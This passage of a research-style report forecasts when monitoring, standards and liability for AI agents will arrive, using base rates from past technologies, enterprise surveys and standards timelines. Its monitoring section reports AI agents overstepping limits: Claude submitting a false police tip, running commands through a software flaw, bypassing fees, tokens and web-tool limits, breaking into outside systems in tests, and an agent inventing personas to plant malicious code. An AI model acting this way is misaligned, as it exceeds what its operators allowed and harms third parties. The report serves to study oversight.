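| Strand and cases | Number of cases | Spread of calendar lag | Spread of lag ÷ diffusion time |
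|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, all | 10 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Monitoring, released since 1995 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Standards, all | 9 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Standards, released since 1995 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Liability, all | 5 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

Across all the cases, the proportional and fixed-lag hypotheses fit about equally well for both monitoring and standards. In the recent cases, the proportional hypothesis fits better for monitoring and the fixed-lag hypothesis fits better for standards. Each of these results depends on a single technology, so they don't establish that standards committees keep their own pace while monitoring follows use. Without smartphones, a fixed lag fits the recent monitoring cases better (0.29 against 0.43), and it also fits the liability cases better. Without cloud computing, a proportional lag fits the recent standards cases better.

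A regression allows for something in between. It fits

ln(lag) = a + b × ln(diffusion time)

where b is 0 if the lag is fixed and 1 if it is proportional. The estimate of b is 0.48 for monitoring and 0.53 for standards. At b = 0.5, a technology that spreads twice as fast gets oversight in about 71% of the time, since 0.5^0.5 = 0.71. The 95% confidence interval for monitoring runs from −0.30 to 1.26, and the one for standards is wider still, so the data rule out neither hypothesis. Even the middling estimate may owe something to history. Newer technologies spread faster, but they also arrived when more regulators existed, and ten cases can't separate the two effects.

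Agents themselves provide a little more evidence. If the lag for monitoring shrank in proportion to the time agents took to spread through software work, its median would be 8 × 2/8 = 2 years from release, or around the middle of 2026. Effective monitoring hasn't arrived. If lags vary as much as in the recent cases, the chance of still waiting after two and a half years would be 41% under that hypothesis and 89% under a fixed lag. This favours a fixed lag by about two to one, but the two hypotheses fit almost equally well if the diffusion time is instead five years, the figure for the whole economy.

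A lag between fixed and proportional also makes sense given how rules come about. People must first notice a problem, which happens sooner if more of them use the technology. Institutions must then act, which takes time however many users there are. American breach-notification laws fit this pattern, since most of the delay came before anyone filed a successful bill. If regulators recorded separately how long problems with agents took to come to light and how long institutions took to respond, as Liu proposes for robots, the records would eventually provide a much better test than ten old technologies do.

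### How fast governments have responded to AI

Governments began to pay much more attention to AI once it became popular. In one analysis of a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, events concerning AI rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The rise came soon after an AI product gained a mass audience, much as the proportional hypothesis would predict.

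The evidence is weaker than the rise suggests. A rate of 0.15 a month is only about 14 events in almost eight years, so the ratio would halve if the list had missed another 14. The count includes regulatory events of any kind, whether or not they changed anything. The statistical tests also couldn't establish whether public attention led to regulation or attention, new products and regulation all rose together.

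In the same analysis, the number of binding rules rose 2.4 times after 2023, while adoption of AI by US businesses rose 8.4 times. The adoption figure is doubtful because it puts the share of businesses using AI in September 2025 at 43.8%, more than twice what the Census Bureau found that winter. The analysis also has China taking about five months to introduce binding rules after GPT-4 and eight and a half after ChatGPT, but China's median delay across all AI capabilities was ten months in one calculation and 31 in another. The US and UK had too few binding rules in effect by the end of 2025 to calculate a median.

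Rules aimed at agents are at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that the senator was still preparing legislation, about two years after agents went on sale. In September the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described governments' response to a run of agent incidents as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". Some states have moved faster on the underlying models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful AI, namely California, New York and Illinois. Early steps seem to follow public attention fairly closely, while rules that would cover most deployed agents are taking longer.

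### What could shorten the lag

Laws that predate agents can shorten the lag. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after its launch by applying the GDPR, whereas a new statute would have taken years.

Existing law helps only if it covers the new problem. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the EU considers its rules adequate for increasingly capable models, but that legal experts doubt how far its powers extend when AI systems break out of tests and enter other companies' computers. Even a broadly drafted law may not fit new technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976. Lawmakers tried to make it technology-neutral, but video recorders and streaming still led to disputes over it. An early law can also be the wrong one. Deloitte describes British rules, written for steam locomotives,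 that required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. The rules stayed in force until 1896 and held back the first cars.

Most agents rely on a few model suppliers, which is probably the most important reason to expect monitoring to come sooner for agents than it did for connected devices. Those devices had many manufacturers, each of which had to change its own products.

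AI can also do some of the oversight, as it did during the break-in at Hugging Face. Regulators could use similar tools to read incident reports or draft rules, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But faster drafting doesn't shorten a consultation period or produce a majority in the Senate, and companies that oppose a rule can use AI to write their objections.

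### What could lengthen the lag

Software suppliers can add agents to products that customers already own. An update can put an agent in thousands of offices on the same day, without a purchase that would prompt someone to check the risks. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology contrasts this with the internet of the 1990s, when high prices and slow connections gave people years to learn before they used it much. Instant deployment gives neither users nor institutions that time. It also hides adoption, and regulators are unlikely to respond to use that nobody reports.

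Anyone with enough computing power can run a model with downloadable weights, which weakens the control that suppliers provide. According to Import AI (2026), once such models can support capable agents, the ability to control agents through companies' own platforms "drops to zero". That is true of agents running on those models, but not necessarily of others. Many companies may keep paying for a hosted service because it is easier. Effective oversight requires covering most deployments, not all, so downloadable models would delay it only if they ran a large share of agents or if customers moved to them to escape the controls.

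Lobbying and rivalry between states could delay the rules themselves. Lobbying by London's financial firms helped remove a speed limit from Europe's trading law, and AI companies have at least as much at stake. Many politicians want AI to spread faster anyway (The Irish Times, *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 2026), and a 2025 US executive order explicitly aimed to remove barriers to American dominance in AI. But rivalry has also encouraged the EU to regulate early so that it can set the terms for others.

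It is unclear whether these forces will shorten or lengthen the lag overall. Existing regulatory powers and concentrated suppliers should bring the first controls sooner, but embedded and downloadable agents make it harder to extend those controls to most deployments. Lobbying and political rivalry also affected several of the older technologies, so the base rate already includes some of their effect. Together, these forces justify a wide range more than a different central estimate.

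### Whether agents will spread slowly where mistakes are costly

The analysis so far assumes that agents will spread quickly. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because its effects depend on people and organisations changing how they work.

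Their argument separates several stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists as invention of a method, product innovation, adoption by users, and diffusion, including changes to organisations, laws and norms. Each stage has its own maximum speed, and later stages depend on earlier ones. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that although many US adults used generative AI, they did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

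Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. On this view, agents won't do much consequential work until someone makes them reliable, so oversight has time to catch up.

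The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive users determine how fast adoption happens. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which did not require hospitals to buy a system or make a formal decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys evidently asked different questions, but even the lower figure means that some doctors use AI in consequential work.

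*ai is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that slow adoption by institutions is evidence about institutions but provides little evidence about the technology. It also considers the personal computer a poor comparison for AI and prefers social media, search and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. The first objection matters less here than in the wider debate, because a forecast of oversight is a forecast about institutions, and evidence that they are slow is directly relevant to it.

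Narayanan and Kapoor accept that releasing a product to everyone at once has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they argue that deployment isn't diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in two months but took about a year to add the next 100 million. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, however, reports that the annualised revenues of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after that first burst. This suggests that adoption lasted, since people and companies don't usually pay that much for something they have stopped using.

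The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) holds that the framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, which could happen if AI starts to improve itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They add that institutions need serious reform to do their job, which gives little reason to expect oversight to keep up without help.

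Forecasts of fast adoption and forecasts of slow adoption are probably both right, but about different kinds of work. A programmer or an online shopper can start using an agent today, but a hospital that wants one to prescribe drugs needs approval, insurance and new procedures. This difference supports forecasting separate adoption dates for software work and for the whole economy. In work with strict formal rules, staff may use agents privately long before their employer decides whether to adopt them, in which case regulators would have less time than the slow official adoption suggests.

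### The adjustment for all three strands

The adjustment multiplies the base-rate lag by

(agents' diffusion time / recent technologies' diffusion time)^b

The recent technologies' diffusion time is eight years.

| Response to adoption | Multiplier, whole economy (5 years) | Multiplier, software work (2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag (b = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway (b = 0.5) | 0.79 | 0.50 |
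| Proportional lag (b = 1) | 0.63 | 0.25 |

The central estimate for the multiplier is 0.8, which assumes that institutions respond halfway to the speed of adoption across the whole economy. Economy-wide speed is the better guide because effective oversight has to cover most deployments, including those outside software companies. The low end of the range, 0.5, assumes that institutions respond to the rapid spread in software work, and the high end, 1.0, assumes that they don't respond to speed at all. A multiplier of 0.25 seems too low, since it would have put the median date for effective monitoring in mid-2026.

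All three strands get the same multiplier because excluding a single technology removes the apparent differences between them. The one-year adjustments for machine speed apply after the multiplication.

| Strand | Base-rate median | Adjusted median | Range for the median | Chance by end of 2029, before | Chance by end of 2029, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 8 years | 6.4 years | 4 to 8 years | 26% | 32% (26% to 45%) |
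| Standards | 12 years | 9.6 years | 6 to 12 years | 5% | 12% (5% to 41%) |
| Liability | 14 years | 11 years | 7 to 14 years | – | – |

The adjusted medians are late 2030 for monitoring, early 2034 for standards and the second half of 2035 for liability, counting from a release date in mid-2024. The ranges cover only uncertainty about the effect of adoption, so the full forecasts must have wider ranges. The range for the multiplier is more likely to be too low than too high. A large shift to downloadable models or hidden agents could push the multiplier above 1, while the record contains little evidence that institutions can work more than twice as fast as usual.

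A shorter lag would still leave more people exposed than in the past. For the recent technologies, the median time to both mass adoption and effective monitoring was eight years, so monitoring typically arrived when about a quarter of potential users had the technology. If agents follow the economy-wide adoption curves, between 39% and 55% of firms would have them by late 2030.

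## Forecasting when most agents will be monitored

Monitoring is effective only if it covers most deployed agents and their operators report incidents. An agent's user, the company that deploys it, the supplier of its model and a public body could each do part of this work, but they see different things. If an agent orders a shirt that the user didn't want, the user sees it arrive, and the model's supplier may have the requests that led to the order. A public body usually doesn't find out unless somebody reports the incident.

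### What a model supplier can see

For its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic used Claude to judge from each call's context how risky it was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved. Of the sampled calls, 80% came from agents with some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible.

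People were less involved in more complex work. Claude labeled 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a human, compared with 67% of calls on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. When Anthropic's researchers checked the labels by hand, those that reported no human involvement were nearly always right.

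The study's other source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Experienced users approved fewer actions by hand but interrupted more often. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask works as supervision only when the model recognises that it is unsure, and an agent that had misread "do not buy" would have no reason to ask.

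Anthropic's data can't show how agents built on other companies' models behave. Anthropic also can't link separate API requests into a single task, see checks that a customer applies later, or reliably tell a test from real work. Its sample counts actions rather than agents, so busy agents dominate it, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. For example, suppose two coding agents with safeguards make 400 calls each, and eight shopping agents without safeguards make 25 each. Then 80% of the calls come from agents with safeguards, even though only 20% of the agents have them.

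Outsiders can check very little of this. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 135 safety entries (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other entries. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model. The researchers used public information and did no testing, so a blank means that they found nothing, and the developer may still monitor its agent closely. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

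The suppliers of the three main model families could in principle monitor most of the market. But a supplier sees only the requests sent to its model, so it may not know, for example, that a shopper never wanted to buy anything.

### What companies report about themselves

Companies that deploy agents can see more of the context if they look. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Depending on the type of AI, between 54% and 59% said their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control, or losing track of agents' permissions.

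The survey covers chatbots, predictive software and older process automation as well as agents, and the managers were describing their own teams. A system that works without routine review can also still be monitored through automatic limits. The 25% figure is more worrying, because a company can't stop an agent it has lost track of.

A March 2026 survey by the consultancy EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, used a stricter measure. It found that 38% of organisations monitored AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. Only 17% monitored what agents sent to one another.

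Even companies that monitor their agents may respond slowly. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of organisations said detection and response took five hours or longer. At 2.7 actions a minute, the average rate in the Hugging Face break-in, an agent would take about 810 actions in five hours.

### Where the 82% and 47.1% come from

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also report that organisations are 82% confident in their governance of agents but actively monitor only 47.1% of them, and they credit both numbers to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the security company Token Security. In that survey, however, 82% was the share of organisations with agents they hadn't known about, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

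The confidence figure and the 47.1% both come from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Claw Times describes a Gravitee survey of 919 executives and practitioners in which 82% of the executives believed their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions. In *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, the blogger t49qnsx7qt-kpanks cites Gravitee's report for the figure that organisations actively monitor or secure 47.1% of their agents on average.

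It is unclear whether 47% is the share of agents that companies monitor or the share they don't. A Gravitee press release (2026), based on a survey of 750 technology leaders, says 47% are unmonitored. According to longform.social, the unmonitored share is 53%, which would leave 47% monitored. It also explains that Gravitee reached a total of 3.15 million agents by multiplying an average of 36.9 by about 85,250 large US and UK businesses. The press release counts 1.5 million agents at risk, which is closer to 47% of that total (1.48 million) than to 53% (1.67 million), so it fits the press release's version. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi use the number both ways in the same paper.

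The monitored share is therefore either 47% or 53%, and 53% would already be most agents. But "monitored or secured" is a loose test, because an agent with restricted permissions and no log might pass it. According to Claw Times, only 21% of the organisations in Gravitee's larger survey could see what their agents were doing as they ran. Probably between 21% and 38% of company agents meet the full definition of monitoring, although both figures count organisations, not agents.

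### Why confidence is higher than coverage

The 82% figure is a share of executives and the 47.1% figure is a share of agents, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure overconfidence. An executive can reasonably trust a policy for the agents on the company's list, but the problem is the agents that aren't on it. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security staff, 68% claimed strong visibility into their agents and 82% had discovered unknown ones, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026). Those shares add up to 150%, so at least half the respondents must have said both. Some of them may have had good visibility because they had looked for unknown agents.

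Agents often work through ordinary accounts, which makes them hard to find. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations have this problem. Even if their logs are complete, they may attribute an agent's order to the employee whose account it used.

Responsibility is also unclear. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. Splunk is a monitoring company owned by Cisco. Of the respondents, 38% said nobody at their organisation clearly owned AI monitoring, and 42% said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible.

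Executives seem to be more confident than security leaders that their organisations can keep track of AI. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* found that 90% of executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools, while its *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that only 47% of 306 security leaders were confident that they could identify all their agents. The size of the gap means little, because the questions differ and Okta sells identity software. Its direction is plausible, since security staff find the unknown agents.

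Confidence may also be growing faster than coverage. In Gravitee's follow-up survey in April 2026, confidence in visibility had risen nine percentage points in four months while coverage had barely changed, according to nocode.tech.

### A false tip to the police

Detection can be slow even at a well-resourced company with direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around a fee or an access token to reach data, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

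One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip about someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't bar it from submitting forms.

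The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but the 81 days from 18 July to 7 October are closer to three months. That period includes both detection and reporting, so Anthropic may have noticed the tip some time before it told the police.

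The timing is clearer in another case. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that turned out, in August, to contain a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious.

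Anthropic had held the record of the January incident for about seven months without anyone noticing the problem. A survey that asks companies whether they keep logs would still have counted those agents as monitored.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It meets the full definition of monitoring for the tests it covers. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. These cases involved tests and internal use, so they don't show what share of customers' agents anyone monitors. However, most customers have fewer people than Anthropic to search their logs.

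### Duties to report incidents

A public body can learn about agents by testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to get malicious code into a real software project. Tests like these show what a model may do, but a public body depends on reports to learn what thousands of companies' agents are doing on a given day.

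The reporting duties that mention AI fall mainly on the developers of powerful models. California requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These laws mostly cover grave harm, so a false tip in a spam folder would probably not qualify. The White House issued its October requirement in response to less serious cases but named no penalty.

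Companies that only use agents must report some incidents under older rules. American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about a computer incident that seriously disrupts their services, and the GDPR gives companies 72 hours to report many breaches of personal data. A company might therefore have to report that an agent leaked a European customer list, but not that it made an unwanted purchase. The AI Act also has a reporting duty for companies that use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring and credit decisions but not ordinary shopping or office work.

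Most of these deadlines start when a company discovers the incident, as under California's 2003 breach law, so a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. Even a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened whatever part of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. A better rule would also require companies to search their logs at set intervals and report how much they had searched. Common standards for logging and identity would make this easier, but they need a separate forecast.

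### Separate forecasts for companies and public bodies

Companies can monitor their agents without a new law, while a general duty to report usually needs one, or at least a regulator with the right powers. The forecasts therefore separate two events:

- **Inside companies:** most of the agents that companies deploy have someone or something recording their actions and able to notice trouble and stop them.
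- **Public bodies:** the operators of most agents must report serious incidents to a public body that can penalise them for failing to.

The seven recent technologies behind the 8-year base rate can be split in the same way. Private companies ran the controls for smartphones (4 years) and online payments (12 years). States imposed them for driverless cars (1 year), cloud computing (12), drones (14), connected devices (15) and high-frequency trading (22). When every case has finished, the lognormal median is the geometric mean:

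√(4 × 12) = 6.9 years for private controls

(1 × 12 × 14 × 15 × 22)^(1/5) = 8.9 years for state controls

Two cases are too few to measure a spread, so both forecasts use the σ of 0.99 from all seven cases. The forecasts in the table multiply each base rate by 0.8 to account for faster adoption, then use the earlier formula to rule out lags shorter than the two and a half years that have already passed.

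| Step | Inside companies | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate from first release | 6.9 years | 8.9 years |
| Multiplied by 0.8 for faster adoption | 5.5 years | 7.1 years |
| Median, counting from mid-2024 | Start of 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| Median after ruling out the time already passed | Late 2031 | Start of 2033 |
| 80% range | September 2027 to late 2046 | End of 2027 to early 2052 |
| Chance by the end of 2029 | 36% | 30% |

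Adjusting for machine speed would move the early end of each range back by one year, to September 2026 for the company date and the end of 2026 for the public date. The adjustment no longer has any effect, because September 2026 has passed and no such duty is in force for the public date. The unadjusted company date also matches the late end of the earlier forecast for automatic brakes.

For companies, current coverage gives a second estimate. If 38% of company agents met the definition in March 2026, and the log-odds of coverage rise by 0.34 a year, the slower of the two rates used for the spread of agents, coverage would pass 50% after 0.49/0.34 = 1.4 years, in August 2027. If coverage was 21% instead, it would take 3.9 years, until early 2030. The midpoint is late 2028, three years before the base-rate median.

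Both methods have serious weaknesses. The base rate for companies draws on only two technologies, and the coverage estimate assumes steady growth, although Gravitee's follow-up found almost none. Unknown agents would also lower the true starting point. Giving the two methods equal weight puts the median for companies in spring 2030. The 80% range stays the same because surveys this weak don't justify narrowing it.

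Penalties could bring the company date forward, as Visa's fines did for card security. A model supplier or an insurer could have a similar effect by requiring customers to monitor their agents. A shift to downloadable models would weaken suppliers' influence and make the later dates more likely.

The forecast for public bodies depends heavily on including driverless cars in the comparison. Without them, the base rate for state controls rises from 9 years to 15, which moves the median to late 2036 even after the adjustment for adoption. The White House requirement is a reason to include them, because it also came soon after release and without a new statute. But the road safety regulator could fine Cruise for an incomplete report, and it dealt with few companies. Agents have far more operators, many of whom don't know how many agents they have. The median stays at the start of 2033, with more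 risk of a later date than an earlier one.

Effective monitoring as first defined requires both events, so its median cannot be earlier than the start of 2033. That is about two years later than the estimate from the adjusted base rate. Most of the difference comes from excluding dates that have already passed, and the rest comes from waiting for the later of the two events.

### Two questions to score later

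**By 31 December 2029, will an independent survey find that most organisations using agents can both record and stop most of their agents' actions?** The survey must cover at least 1,000 such organisations, and a statistical agency or university must run it. If nobody publishes a suitable survey, the question is void. The forecast is 45%, which is below 50% because the median date for companies falls a few months after the deadline.

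**By 31 December 2029, will the US or the EU have a rule in force that requires companies using AI agents to report serious incidents to a public body, with a penalty for failing to?** The rule must apply to agents in general. A duty limited to model developers or high-risk uses doesn't count, and neither does a general law on data breaches. The forecast is 20%, lower than the table's 30% because so much of that figure comes from driverless cars.

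## Forecasting when standards for agents will be required

Work on standards for agents has produced plenty of advice since early 2026, but no recognised body has yet published a testable agent standard that a major buyer or regulator requires.

### From problem statement to requirement

A standards body usually begins by stating the problem. Someone then writes a draft, and members and outsiders comment on it until most of them accept the text. The next step is a conformity test, which checks whether a product follows the text. Finally, a buyer or regulator may require products to pass the test. Many standards never reach this last step. For example, no general law requires the 2015 international standard for cloud security.

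The main standards bodies differ in their powers and procedures. NIST writes guidance and can't regulate companies, although some of its standards bind US federal agencies. ISO's members are national standards bodies, which vote on each draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate, but doesn't certify products. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write some standards at the European Commission's request. Industry groups such as the FIDO Alliance, which develops ways to log in without passwords, can write a specification and test products against it themselves.

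| Work | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on cloud tokens | Executive order, January 2025 | Final text, September 2026 | 20 months |
| NIST guide to "zero trust" security | Project description, October 2020 | Final guide, June 2025 | 56 months |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal | Publication | About 36 months |
| IETF protocol against stolen tokens | Working-group draft, April 2020 | Final text, September 2023 | 41 months |
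| European standards for the AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | First draft open for public comment, October 2025 | 29 months |
| FIDO's first login standards | Alliance's launch, February 2013 | First certified products, May 2015 | 27 months |

The European work took 29 months to get one draft to public comment, six months after the full set of standards was due. FIDO wrote its specifications and started certifying products in less than 29 months.

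Creating a conformity test can add more than a year to the wait after a standard is finished. The OpenID Foundation finished OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, in February 2014 and began certifying products 14 months later. The time between a standard's publication and the date it becomes mandatory varies even more. Merchants had about six months to comply with the card industry's standard, but Europe's standard for connected devices had been out for almost four years before UK law made parts of it compulsory.

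### What the current work requires

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards and open protocols. That month it also published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), a draft concept paper made up mostly of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for Galluzzo's November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project meant to demonstrate the answers was still only planned by then.

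NIST has also published two blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future*, from August, advises companies to build on existing identity standards. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), from October, sets out principles for designing the systems that manage agents' identities. Companies may find both useful, but auditors can't certify companies against a blog post.

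NIST's document on rogue agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is more specific. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and it sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's policies or controls. Unauthorised financial transactions can count, so an agent's unwanted purchase might qualify if it were large enough. An action would not qualify if an attacker caused it by planting malicious instructions.

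An auditor could test some of the practices. For example, it is easy to check whether an agent's network access is limited, where possible, to a list of approved destinations. Another practice is to build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent, but the document gives no time limit for this. It also leaves severity scores for future work. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) confirms that the practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, not for shops that deal with agents.

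The European standards will carry more legal weight. Once the Commission formally recognises one, regulators presume that a company following it meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers, although the company can prove compliance another way. These standards are mainly for high-risk systems, so they wouldn't cover a shopping agent.

Private certification is further along. Auditors can already certify products against AIUC-1, an agent standard from a company that also arranges insurance for agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIUC-1 specifies what a control must achieve, such as "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" (control B006), but not how to enforce it. Two certified companies could therefore have controls of quite different strength. The paper's prototype checks each action against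 written rules outside the model in under ten milliseconds, so a stricter standard could plausibly require a check before every action.

| Work | What it specifies | Can an auditor test it? | Who must follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper and posts | Open questions and advice on identity | No | Nobody |
| US practices on rogue agents | Ten practices for handling incidents | Partly | Nobody |
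| European AI Act standards | Ways to meet the Act's duties | Yes, once finished | Nobody strictly, but following them makes compliance easier to show |
| AIUC-1 | Goals for an agent's controls | Yes | Companies whose customers or insurers ask for it |

AIUC-1 doesn't yet count as a standard in these forecasts, because no recognised body has agreed it. It could count if a standards body adopted it, or if several large buyers jointly required it, as the card networks did with their own standard.

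### What it takes to identify an agent

To decide whether to accept an agent's order, the shirt shop may need to know which agent is asking, whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed it to do. Existing login standards can provide part of each answer.

"Agent" can mean a piece of software or one running copy of it. Thousands of shoppers may each run a copy of the same shopping software, and a copy may create a subagent to handle the checkout. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF's November meeting discussed this problem because login standards haven't always distinguished software from its running copies. A shop that wants to block a faulty product needs to identify the software, while an investigator tracing one bad order needs to identify the copy.

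Two existing standards help inside a company. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify. OAuth lets a person give software an access token, and the service checks what the token permits. A typical token might let the agent use the shopper's account without recording that the agent may look for a shirt under $30 but not buy one. NIST describes a newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that allows more detailed permissions, so a token could in principle include those limits.

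Consumers are harder to cover because many give an agent their password, so the shop sees an ordinary customer and can't identify the agent separately. FIDO is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to the user's identity, but NIST describes that work as still in its early phases. NIST's planned project won't solve this problem at first because it excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains.

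A basic token works for anyone who holds it, like a cinema ticket, and this weakness matters more when many agents carry tokens. The IETF protocol against stolen tokens fixes this by making the software prove that it holds a matching secret key, but services have to adopt the protocol.

Authority is hardest to trace when agents delegate to other agents. If a shopper's agent asks a second agent to compare prices and the second asks a third to place the order, the shop needs to know whether the third still has the shopper's permission. WorkOS, which sells login software, notes that NIST treats such chains as an open question. SpruceID, another identity company, wants every working agent to have an identifier linked to its owner, its permissions and a chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person.

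That would help a court decide who pays, but it could also expose a lot about the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs only some of this information. If every service saw the same permanent identifier, companies could combine their records and work out the rest. A good standard would let a shop confirm that an agent has permission to buy without necessarily learning who gave it.

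Even perfect identification wouldn't settle whether to accept the order, as *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) points out. Asking the shopper each time isn't a complete answer either, since NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without thinking.

Work on agent identity is past the problem statement but has not reached a draft. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, released version 1.0 of *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March, but it is design guidance. At the IETF, a proposed effort on tracing what agents do and for whom had only an exploratory session in November, the kind the IETF usually holds before deciding whether to form a working group. If NIST's project starts in early 2027 and takes as long as its zero trust guide did, the final version will appear in late 2031.

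### Whether to standardise now or wait

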